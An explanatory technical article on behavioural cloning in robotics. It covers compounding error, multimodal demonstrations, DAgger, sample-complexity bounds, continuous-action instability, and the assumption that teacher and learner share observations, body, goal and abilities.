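# Behavioural cloning and the assumption that the teacher faces the same problem as the learner

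## What behavioural cloning does and what it assumes about the teacher

Behavioural cloning trains an artificial agent to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. For example, a person drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the situation at each moment and what the person did in it. A learning program then fits a rule that predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation, and the agent acts by following that rule. The person, or a program in the same role, is called the teacher, and the agent is the learner. Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning, the wider family of techniques for learning to act from examples of someone else's actions.

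Behavioural cloning is appealing because it needs neither a reward function nor trial and error. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour so that a machine can search for behaviour with a high score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that such formulas are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit a badly chosen one in ways nobody wanted. Trial and error is expensive and sometimes dangerous with a physical machine. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists work on the idea from 1964 onwards, including ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with one hidden layer of five units that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, started from a policy fitted to human play.

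Copying the teacher works only if the teacher's action is also a good action for the learner, and the fitting procedure does not check whether it is.

### A person driving a robot by remote control

A small wheeled robot might deliver parcels along an office corridor. For an hour, a person drives it with a joystick while watching its camera feed on a screen.

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, heading, speed and wheel grip, and where each person in the corridor is walking. Gammelli and colleagues define it strictly as the smallest set of variables that, together with the later control inputs, determines the system's future, regardless of how the system reached that state. An observation is what the sensors deliver, which is usually much less than the full state. A satellite-positioning receiver may give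 a robot's position but not its heading. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

An action is what the driver does at one moment, here a joystick setting. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a work on cloning in a driving simulator, represents an action as three numbers, with throttle and brake between 0 and 1 and steering between −1 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a for each observation o, written π(a | o). A demonstration is the recorded sequence of the teacher's observations and actions over one complete run. The horizon is the number of decisions in a run, so a one-minute drive at twenty decisions a second has a horizon of 1,200.

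### From recordings to a policy

An hour of driving at that rate yields 72,000 pairs of observation and action, which make up all the training data. The designer then picks a model for the policy, typically a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are together called θ. The network takes in a camera picture and outputs a probability for each possible action (for simplicity, left, straight or right).

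Fitting the policy means choosing θ so that the recorded actions come out as probable as possible. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the N recorded pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A pair adds 0.22 to the sum if the network gave probability 0.8 to the action the driver took, and 4.6 if it gave that action probability 0.01. Training adjusts θ in many small steps to lower the average.

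In the limit of plentiful data and a flexible network, a clone reproduces how often the teacher took each action in each situation. Suppose the same picture occurs a hundred times in the records, and the driver steered left in seventy cases and right in thirty. The loss on those pairs is lowest when the policy gives 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right. Osa and colleagues express the same fact in terms of information theory. Maximising likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's distribution q to the learner's distribution p, which is the average of log q − log p over the teacher's behaviour. Only log p depends on θ, so the fit needs recordings of the teacher but no access to what the teacher was thinking.

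After training, the person puts down the joystick and the network controls the robot. Twenty times a second, the robot feeds its camera picture to the network, draws an action from the resulting probabilities (or takes the most probable one) and carries it out. Each action moves the robot and so changes the next picture, whereas in training the network's guesses never moved anything. For that reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* warns against inferring driving competence from a low prediction error on recordings not used in training. That error measures accuracy only in situations the teacher reached, and small copying mistakes can carry the learner into situations the teacher never recorded. This process is known as compounding error.

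### Half left, half right

Joystick positions vary continuously, and for continuous actions many implementations replace log-likelihood with squared error. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among people, presents negative log-likelihood for discrete actions and, for continuous ones, the squared distance between the policy's action and the human driver's. With squared error, the network outputs a single action and no probabilities.

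Now put a box in the middle of the corridor. In half the demonstrations the driver passes it on the left (steering −1), in the other half on the right (steering +1), and the camera picture at the moment of decision is the same. If the network puts out steering m for that picture, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1.$$

The error is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1, but m = 0 means driving straight into the box. Each of the driver's actual choices has an error of 2. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the formula already gives the error for an unlimited number of them. Switching to absolute error helps little, because ½|m + 1| + ½|m − 1| equals 1 for every m from −1 to 1, so hitting the box has the same error as passing it.

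The trouble comes from assuming that the data's distribution has a single peak. Osa and colleagues show that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising likelihood under a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only one. When the data form two clusters, the fitted peak falls between them.

Experiments support the algebra. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and the clone trained with squared error pushed the block forward into the obstacle. *ABC* (2022) isolates the cause more clearly, using a simulated agent that starts in one corner of a square and must reach either of two other corners. The training data contained 1,000 efficient runs to each target. When trained on the runs to only one target, the clone scored above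 750, better than the average demonstration in either set (717 and 708). When trained on both sets together, it output a steering value of −0.07, the mean of the two options, and failed to earn a meaningful reward, even though every demonstration was good.

Predicting a distribution removes this fault. If the network outputs probabilities for left, straight and right, the loss is lowest when they are one half, zero and one half, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The loss grows without limit as the probability of "straight" approaches one. An action drawn from the fitted policy therefore goes left or right and never into the box. For continuous steering, the same remedy needs an output distribution that can have two peaks. A mixture of bell curves can provide this, as can a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections.

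The remedy helps, but *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies of this kind can still lose some of the options in the demonstrations. A policy that makes actions by smoothly transforming noise cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated options unless the transformation is very steep in places or some of the probability lands on the actions in between. The policy may also fail to stick to a choice. A robot that samples a new action twenty times a second may choose left and then right before it has moved far enough for its view to change. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion clone could express both a left and a right turn in simulated city driving but could also be inconsistent when it had no route to follow.

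### Other ways to learn, and what they cost in interaction

Cloning needs no interaction at all once the recordings exist. Its main rivals all need some.

In interactive imitation, for which DAgger is the standard algorithm, the learner acts and the teacher labels the situations it reaches with the right action. The drawbacks are that this takes the teacher's time in every round and that a half-trained learner has to be allowed to act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the teacher's goal from the demonstrations, expressed as a reward function, and trains a policy to achieve it. The teacher isn't needed after the demonstrations, but the learner usually needs many practice runs or a good model of how the world responds. Reinforcement learning uses a reward and trial and error, without a teacher, and typically takes the most practice of all these methods.

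How much that matters depends on where the practice happens. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts use time, equipment and energy, often need a person to supervise and reset the scene, and risk breaking something when they fail. An accurate simulator that takes few resources to run avoids most of these problems, and Gammelli and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may then be the better choice.

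### Five conditions on the teacher

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, write the general imitation problem as the search for parameters θ that minimise

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{s \in \tau} \ell\big(\pi_\psi(s),\, \pi_\theta(s)\big),$$

where τ runs over the teacher's recorded sequences, ℓ measures disagreement, π with subscript ψ is the teacher's policy and π with subscript θ the learner's. The same s goes into both policies, and both return an action from the same set. The notation has settled, before any data arrives, that teacher and learner face the same situations with the same options. Gavenski and colleagues also take the teacher to be proficient at the task, though they avoid the common word "expert" because expert knowledge is not a requirement of their definition.

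A very good teacher can be the wrong one to copy if the teacher's problem differs from the learner's. Behavioural cloning assumes that the two problems are the same. We can call this the symmetric-teacher assumption, though the term is not standard in the field. It has five conditions: the same observations, the same body and actions, the same goal and role, the same abilities, and a teacher who is doing the task rather than giving a lesson. The loss does not show when one of these conditions fails, because it only compares the learner's action with the teacher's. A clone can therefore score perfectly while doing something useless or harmful.

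Behavioural cloning assumes that the learner observes what the teacher observes. For example, a man who copies his neighbour's habit of taking an umbrella on some mornings, but never hears the forecast his neighbour hears, will end up carrying one at random.

Researchers have discussed this condition, that teacher and learner have the same state information, more openly than the others. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call it an "unstated assumption in much of the work" on imitation learning. They add that it guarantees that a learner with a powerful enough model can behave like the teacher. Osa and colleagues had already written that teacher and learner often observe the environment differently, and that anyone setting up an imitation problem should take this into account. In their example, a person steers around an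 obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect, and the robot learns to make the same detour when there is no obstacle. The difference can also favour the robot, which may record some things more accurately and more often than a person can.

In the corridor, a driver who watches only the camera picture has the same view as the robot. If she walks beside the robot, she may hear footsteps around a corner and slow down. The records then contain pictures of an empty corridor, some with fast driving and some with slow, and the clone will mix the two, a result called policy averaging. A distribution with two peaks does not solve this problem. Left and right were both safe with the box, but at the corner only one speed is right on any given occasion, and the picture does not show which.

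Some differences in observation are harmless. If the driver listens to the radio and it doesn't affect her driving, the clone loses nothing by not hearing it. According to Swamy and colleagues' account of earlier theoretical work, the harm comes from information that influences the teacher's action but isn't reflected in anything the learner receives. They also cite successes in driving and legged walking with learners that had less information than their teachers, so a breach of this condition is a reason for worry but doesn't prove that the clone will fail.

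**The same body and actions.** A child who copies a tall cook's reach for the top shelf closes her hand on air.

Osa and colleagues give the robotic counterpart, a motion captured from a person that a humanoid robot cannot physically perform. They also supply the mathematics that shows where the condition enters. Let q(τ) be the probability that the teacher produces a whole sequence τ of states x and actions a, and p(τ) the probability that the learner does. If both have the same body, and both act on the state, then

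$$\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{L}(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi^{E}(a_t \mid x_t)},$$

with L for the learner's policy and E for the teacher's. Each sequence also depends on physics, that is, on the probability of the next state given the present state and action. Those terms are identical for teacher and learner, so they cancel. Match the teacher's action probabilities at every step and whole runs match as well. With a different body the terms stay in, and the same actions lead somewhere else.

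Recording demonstrations by remote control, called teleoperation, meets this condition because the joystick commands go to the robot's own motors. The condition is guaranteed only for that robot. If the policy runs on a second robot with worn wheels, the cancellation fails again.

**The same goal and role.** A diner who learns restaurant manners by copying the waiter will carry other people's plates to the kitchen.

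The waiter and the diner may both want a pleasant evening at that table but have different parts to play in it, so role has to be considered separately from goal. Cloning is vulnerable to differences in either because, as *Ratatouille* explains, the demonstrated behaviour encodes the task's objectives only implicitly. If the corridor driver likes to swing past the coffee machine, the clone learns the detour along with the delivery and cannot tell them apart.

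**The same abilities.** A beginner copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice and has no idea what to play next.

The teacher and learner also face different problems if they differ in speed, memory, computation or knowledge. A driver with quick reactions can approach a doorway fast because she can brake late. A robot that takes half a second to process a picture ought to approach slowly, even though it has the same motors, camera and errand. The driver may also remember that the far door was locked on the last run, which a network that receives one picture at a time cannot do. Knowledge overlaps with observation here, since a notice about a broken lift affects the driver's route in the same way whether she reads it today or read it yesterday. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that a policy that is optimal for the teacher may not be optimal for an agent with different dynamics, a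 different body or different capabilities.

Copying the teacher is also a problem when the learner can do more than the teacher can. Osa and colleagues mention robots with more than two arms, which a human operator can hardly demonstrate how to use. A robot that copied a two-armed person would leave its other arms idle.

Behavioural cloning assumes that the teacher is doing the task rather than demonstrating it for the learner. For example, a driving instructor might turn his whole head to the mirror so that the pupil notices. A pupil who copies this takes his eyes off the road for longer than he needs to.

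The best action for teaching a task can differ from the best action for doing it, even for the same person with the same goal. Osa and colleagues describe a formal version of this, a two-player game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The human knows the reward function and the robot does not, and the human may do well to choose an action that earns less reward on the task itself but gives the robot more information. A robot that interprets such a demonstration as a message can learn from it what the human wants, but a clone only copies the action. If the corridor driver knows the session is being recorded and creeps past the box with a metre to spare to make the manoeuvre clear, a robot cloned from that driving will creep past boxes on its deliveries.

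## What is proved when teacher and learner face the same problem

Even if the driver of the corridor robot meets all five conditions, a clone of her driving can still end up against a wall, because it learns from a limited number of recordings and its own actions determine which pictures come next. Such a failure is not due to a mismatched teacher, so it helps to know how much error these two causes can produce.

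### How one mistake leads to others

Let the horizon be T decisions, each worth at most one point. Suppose the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, and the clone disagrees with her in a fraction ε of the situations she reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the clone's mistakes can compound and that the bound on its loss grows with T².

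The argument is short. The chance that a run of T decisions contains any disagreement is at most εT. Until the first disagreement, the clone has done exactly what the driver would have done and has lost nothing. Afterwards it may be looking at a picture unlike anything in the recordings. Its training puts no limit on what it does there, so it may lose every point in the run. If J stands for the expected total of points, then

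$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{clone}) \;\le\; \varepsilon T \cdot T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 the bound is 100 points, which is the whole score and therefore tells us nothing. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch a finer count. If the clone errs independently at each step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never finds its way back, it loses the T − t + 1 points from there to the end. The expected loss is

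$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

which comes to about 37 points out of 100. Now suppose that the clone is back on familiar ground one step after each mistake. Each mistake then costs one point, and the expected loss is εT, or 1 point. The clone's error rate is 1% in both cases, and the loss differs by a factor of 37.

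The quadratic growth in loss is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. With recovery, the loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

Mistakes can compound even when none of them is fatal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, taking its own previous output as the next input. The program errs 1% of the time when that input is correct, but by Kääriäinen's formula it makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

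All of this takes the error rate ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a clone learns the teacher's policy perfectly from one demonstration in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the quadratic loss can occur. The example shows how much loss an error rate of ε can cause, but not how low the error rate will be after n demonstrations.

### DAgger: the learner drives and the teacher labels

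If the clone makes mistakes in situations the driver never recorded, one remedy is to ask her what to do in them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For the corridor robot, it works as follows.

1. The driver steers the robot through some runs, and the training program fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The robot drives itself with that policy, drifts towards a wall or stops in front of a chair, and records what its camera sees.
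3. The driver goes through those pictures and gives, for each, the joystick setting she would have chosen.
4. The training program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The robot and driver repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies are bad and can waste a round on states that no later policy will visit. The algorithm therefore lets the teacher make some of the decisions at first, chosen at random, and reduces the teacher's share from round to round.

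In this guarantee, unlike in the quadratic bound, ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher in the situations that the *learner* reaches, and u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner makes the first t decisions in a run and the teacher makes the rest, giving the learner one more decision changes the outcome only if the learner disagrees with the teacher there, and then by at most u. Repeating this step until the learner makes all T decisions gives a total loss of at most uTε. In the worked example, with u = 1, that is 1 point out of 100. But if one wrong turn sends the robot down the stairs, u is about as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

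Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger reaches a loss of about uTε, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function and unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the simplest version of the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with u²T², which is on the order of 10,000 for u = 1 and T = 100.

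Results in practice were much better than that. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a person supplied joystick settings for driving a kart on a floating track that it could fall off. The learner was a linear rule working from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and did not fall at all after 15.

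Ross and colleagues also ran experiments on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the clone often got stuck against an obstacle. Its teacher always jumped from a distance, so the recordings contained no example of what to do when Mario was already touching one. DAgger fixed this because Mario got stuck in the early rounds and the teacher labelled those moments with the actions it would take. But the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the learner worked from features of the picture, so this isn't a clean test of a teacher and learner facing the same problem.

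A third test, on handwriting recognition, shows that DAgger helps little when actions barely affect later inputs. The program read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It got 83.6% of characters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger takes a lot of the teacher's time. In the kart experiment, 20 rounds of about 1,000 pictures, at five pictures a second, come to about 67 minutes of driving to label. The teacher also has to know the right action in situations she would never have got into herself, and to judge it from a drive she isn't controlling, without feeling the kart respond to her correction. A planning program can do all this easily, but a person may well steer worse under these conditions than she does at the wheel.

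### How many demonstrations a clone needs

Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how low the error rate gets in the simplest setting, called tabular. The learner treats each of S possible situations as unrelated to the others, and the right action may differ from one time step to the next. The clone copies the teacher wherever it has seen her act and guesses everywhere else.

A situation that comes up with probability p at some step is absent from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the error rate, which is always below 1/n. Across S situations, the error rate is at most S/n. Substituting this for ε in εT² gives a loss of order ST²/n. With 50 situations and a horizon of 100, reducing the loss to one point takes 500,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

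Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no other method can beat this rate in the worst case, even if it can question the teacher during its n runs, as DAgger does. A learner that arrives somewhere new knows neither the teacher's action nor where any action leads, and the proof uses a problem in which a wrong guess there adds to the loss for the rest of the run. This is consistent with the DAgger guarantee, which improves on εT² only when u is small. An exact model of the environment helps more. If the learner has one and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, a method called Mimic-MD reduces the loss to order ST^(3/2)/n.

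These results made the quadratic penalty look like a basic fact about cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They study cloning with the negative log-likelihood loss, and they describe what the learner can represent by a set of candidate policies Π. The number of candidates is |Π|, and its logarithm measures how much information it takes to single one out. They call the teacher deterministic if she always acts the same way in the same situation. If such a teacher's policy is among the candidates and the total score of a run lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

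$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{clone}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a clone errs in 1% of its decisions over runs of 100 decisions. If the mistakes fall independently, 63% of runs contain at least one. Most demonstrations would then contradict the clone, and the fitting procedure would have rejected it in favour of a better candidate. Suppose instead that all the mistakes fall in one run out of a hundred, in which the clone is wrong from start to finish. A few dozen demonstrations could easily miss that run, but the clone loses points only there, an average of one point per run. The quadratic bound assumes mistakes that are both hard to detect and spread over most runs, but with a small set of candidates, the demonstrations would reveal mistakes that widespread.

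The proof makes this exact by counting whole runs that contain any disagreement between teacher and clone. If the teacher is deterministic, the probability of such a run is the same whether the teacher or the clone chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The rate measured on the teacher's runs therefore also applies to the clone's own runs, without a factor of T.

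This bound is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because the horizon T can enter the formula through either R or the size of the policy set. If every step is worth up to a point, R equals T and the loss is linear in the horizon, but if only the final delivery earns a point, R is 1 however long the corridor is. In the tabular problem, the learner fits a separate rule for each time step, so log |Π| is T times as large as it would be for a single rule. Each of the hundred rules can be wrong in some place that the demonstrations missed, so mistakes can be both hard to detect and widespread. If R also equals T, the bound is of order T²/n, which matches the lower bound. Most practical clones use the same network at every time step, so the linear rate is the relevant one for them.

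Some teachers vary their actions in the same situation, and cloning these "stochastic" teachers can take far more data. For example, the driver might face a single decision and go left or right equally often, with only left earning a point. The clone's fitted share of left turns is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 recordings and 0.5 percentage points after 10,000, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. The table gives the rates when each step is worth up to one point, leaving out constants and minor terms. The last column assumes a horizon of 100 and a log size of 10 for the set of policies (or of rules at each step).

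| Teacher | Learner's policies | Order of the loss | Demonstrations for a loss of about 1 point in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One rule for all steps | T log\|Π\| / n | 1,000 |
| Deterministic | A separate rule for each step | T² log\|Π per step\| / n | 100,000 |
| Stochastic, worst case | One rule for all steps | T √(log\|Π\| / n) | 100,000 |

The worst case for a stochastic teacher is when her choices differ in value. If she passes the box sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and both are equally good, the slow term in the bound of Foster and colleagues vanishes and the faster rate returns. Rajaraman and colleagues get a rate close to 1/n even for teachers whose choices differ in value. But they average over all the data sets the teacher might have produced, and if one side of the box were better, the lucky and unlucky data sets would cancel out. Anyone with a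 single data set who wants to know how far its clone's performance may be from the teacher's needs the slower rate.

Foster and colleagues also conclude that DAgger doesn't generally need less data than log-likelihood cloning, though it does when the learner has a separate rule at each step. For a deterministic teacher and a learner with one rule for all steps, they construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, including DAgger, loses on the order of T/n, even though mistakes are recoverable. Interaction can't help with a situation so rare that neither teacher nor learner meets it in n runs.

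Their experimental results match the formula. They used reinforcement learning to train teachers to make a simulated figure walk and to play the Atari game *BeamRider*, then cloned the teachers and varied the length of the runs. On a score rescaled to remove the effect of length, the clones did no worse on long runs than on short ones. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The results depend on realizability, the assumption that the teacher's policy is among those the learner can choose from. This assumption can fail even when the teacher and learner have the same observations and goals. The network may be too small to represent the teacher's policy, or the teacher may act on a plan that no single picture reveals. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that interaction may have benefits their comparison leaves out because of practical considerations, such as a policy set that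 doesn't contain the teacher's policy.

### Continuous actions

In the argument about whole runs, any difference between the clone's action and the teacher's counts as a mistake. That makes sense for moves in a board game. But if the driver steers at 0.3000 and the clone at 0.3001, that also counts as a mistake, and the clone will make one at practically every step. Steering errors are better measured by the distance between the two actions, and the effect of small errors depends on whether the machine's motion shrinks or magnifies them.

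Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study exponentially stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the teacher does. The teacher is deterministic and smooth, so she reacts to similar situations with similar actions. They prove that in some such problems, every smooth deterministic clone has an error in operation that is exponentially larger, as a function of the horizon, than the error achievable on the teacher's recordings. The result holds however the clone was trained, so it covers reinforcement learning from fixed recordings and inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, as well as cloning.

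A small example shows how copying can make a stable machine unstable. Suppose two robots, when not steered, each keep 90% of their offset x from the centre line at each step, so they slowly drift back. On the first robot, steering by u adds u to the offset. Its driver steers by −0.8x, which leaves 10% of the offset after each step. The second robot's steering is reversed, so u is subtracted. A clone of the first driver would turn x into 0.9x + 0.8x = 1.7x on this robot, and an offset of one thousandth would grow past 1 in 14 steps.

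The proof uses a choice like this between two worlds, each with its own teacher, where the learner has too little data to tell them apart. The systems must have at least two dimensions, so that the learner has to copy the teacher closely to do well on the recorded situations. Any policy the learner then adopts makes one of the two worlds unstable. A learner that knew how its machine responded to commands could, in principle, avoid this.

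The theorem is about smooth deterministic policies and those that only add the same noise everywhere, so other kinds of policy may do better. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems. A clone trained with squared error drifted badly, while a diffusion policy, whose randomness can vary with the situation, drifted less. The clones that did best used action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries them all out before taking another observation. Chunks of four and eight actions both improved on one action at a time. During a chunk, the clone's errors cannot affect its next decision, and a stable machine has time to settle. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by saying that they can represent several ways of doing a task, as with the box in the corridor, but here the teacher had only one way.

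In the same simulation, sending no commands or random ones produced larger errors at first but smaller ones than every clone by the end, because those errors did not accumulate. Simchowitz and colleagues designed the system as a worst case. The simulated walker in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the problem when the teacher's steering stabilises the machine and her runs are spread widely enough over the possible situations. If the machine can be unstable, they show that exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that has only recordings, including chunking.

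Many robot systems divide each action into bins and predict a bin instead of a continuous value, much as a language model predicts a word. With 256 bins for steering between −1 and 1, the executed action is within about 0.004 of the intended one. More data won't remove that error, but Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that under two conditions it compounds at most polynomially with the horizon. They also prove that, under these conditions, the part of the loss due to limited data matches the best possible rate.

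Cao and Xie first require stability. In the exponential version, an action error made k steps ago changes the present state by at most Cηᵏ times the error's size, where C is a constant and η is below 1. With C = 1 and η = 0.9, steering errors of 0.004 at every step add up to a displacement of at most 0.04, however long the run. They also require the binned policy to be smooth in a probabilistic sense. A small change in the situation may shift the action slightly but must not make a very different action suddenly likely. Equal bins suit this condition because a policy that crosses a boundary moves only to the neighbouring bin. A learned code for actions can be accurate on average over the recordings and still break the condition, and they show that the loss can then be large.

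### What interaction is good for

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026), Viano, Moulin and colleagues ask why practitioners find interaction useful if log-likelihood cloning needs no more data than DAgger in the common case. They look for the answer in what the learner has to be able to represent.

A teacher's policy can be complicated in ways that don't affect the score. The corridor driver may follow an intricate habit in choosing whether to pass boxes on the left or the right, even when both sides are equally good. A clone has to reproduce this habit, but the teacher's value function could be much simpler. It gives the expected score for taking each action now and following the teacher afterwards, which is the same for both sides.

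Viano and colleagues propose an algorithm called OVI that needs only a set of candidate functions containing the teacher's value function. OVI lets the learner act, then asks the teacher what she would have done in the situations the learner reached. The learner never sees a score, so it cannot tell which candidate is right. OVI therefore adjusts the policy until no candidate gives the teacher's choices a much higher value than the learner's. It does this one time step at a time, starting with the first, so that each step's policy trains on situations the earlier steps' policies produce.

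Viano and colleagues also prove that this gain requires interaction. In the worst case, a method that uses only recordings, and assumes only that the value function is among its candidates, needs data in proportion to the number of situations or the complexity of the teacher's policy. They tested OVI on standard simulated control tasks with a teacher network 64 units wide and progressively narrower learners. It did better than cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on value functions, by the largest margin with the narrowest learners. A learner too small to represent its teacher's policy does not fully meet the condition of equal abilities, so OVI is partly correcting for a mismatch between teacher and learner.

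The proof gives an upper limit on how many questions the learner needs to ask the teacher. This limit grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and halving the permitted loss multiplies it by sixteen. The experiments used only ten rounds of questions.

### Clones with unlimited data

Most of the bounds above shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. With unlimited demonstrations, a matched teacher and a large network, a clone ought to be nearly perfect. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested something close to this. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm somewhat as a human operator would, smoothly along varied paths, with occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. A single processor could generate up to 200,000 demonstration steps per second, so a clone could train on fresh data throughout.

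On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time almost always failed. Clones that output 25 actions at once, covering half a second of motion, did far better, and a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

Compounding error is one possible explanation, since a policy that decides 25 times as often has 25 times as many chances to go wrong. To test this, Park and Levine trained a policy that chose a new action at every step but based it on a state up to nine steps old, with the delay picked at random. This policy made as many decisions as the failing one but performed strongly, although not as well as the chunked policy. The number of decisions therefore does not fully explain the failure.

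Another possible cause of the failure is the teacher's plan. The teacher, a program, picks a path at the start of a motion and keeps to it, so it has a memory that the learner lacks. A clone that sees only the present state has no record of which path it was following. Park and Levine removed this difference by having the program draw up a new plan at every step. The gap between single actions and chunks narrowed but did not close, so the hidden plan explains only part of the failure. Giving the clone a history of past states lowered its prediction error but could make its performance worse.

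Other findings in the same work suggest that a clone's error on recorded situations is a poor guide to its performance:

- On two tasks, clones kept improving long after their error on held-out recordings had begun to rise.
- Clones trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than clones trained on 30,000 or 50,000 from the same source.
- Performance kept rising with network size up to about half a billion adjustable numbers, although the networks received exact positions and had no images to interpret.

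Park and Levine offer hypotheses for these effects and rule some out, but do not claim to have explained them. Most of their experiments averaged results over only two training runs, and the teachers, though human-like, were programs.

Park and Levine's most informative experiment for the theory changed only the scale of the inputs. They multiplied the position coordinates by 10 or by 0.1, which preserves their information, and trained on unlimited data. The clones had almost identical errors on the teacher's data but very different success rates. On one of the tasks, they also queried the scripted teacher in the states each clone had reached and measured how far the clone's action was from the teacher's. That error tracked success better than the error on the teacher's data did. A bound that starts from ε on the teacher's own situations gives the same guarantee for two clones with equal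 error there, even if their errors differ widely in situations the teacher never reached.

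## What is proved when the teacher knows something the learner does not

The guarantees for cloning a matched teacher assume realizability, meaning that some policy available to the learner reproduces the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher acts on something the learner cannot observe, this assumption fails however large the network is. In the corridor example, no rule based on the camera picture alone can slow the robot exactly when the driver hears footsteps around the corner.

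Privileged information is information that the teacher uses and the learner lacks. Engineers often give it to the teacher on purpose. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that it is convenient to build a teacher from a shortest-path program that knows the whole map, even if the robot that learns from it will have only a camera.

### The clone averages the teacher's choices

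Weihs and colleagues prove exactly what a clone learns from such a teacher. Let s be a state and f(s) the observation that the learner receives in it. The teacher's policy depends on s, the learner's only on f(s). Let μ be the distribution of states in the training data. If the learner can represent any choice of probabilities for each observation, the policy with the lowest expected loss is

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid S)\;\big|\; f(S) = o\big].$$

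The clone's probability of taking each action is the teacher's average probability of taking it over all the states that look like o, weighted by how often each state occurs in the training data. This is called policy averaging. The proof takes three steps.

1. Sort the training situations into groups that share an observation. The learner's probabilities for one observation don't affect the loss in any other group, so we can minimise the loss in each group separately.
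2. Within a group, the learner has to give action a the same probability q(a) in every state. Its expected loss in state s is −Σ π_teacher(a | s) log q(a), summed over the actions. Averaging over the states in the group leaves log q(a) as it is and replaces the teacher's probability with its average, π̄(a). The group's loss is therefore −Σ π̄(a) log q(a).
3. By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result in information theory, this sum is smallest when q equals π̄.

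Suppose the driver hears footsteps on one in five approaches to the corner and slows down each time. The clone can't hear the footsteps and slows down on a random fifth of its approaches, so when somebody is coming, it drives on at full speed four times out of five.

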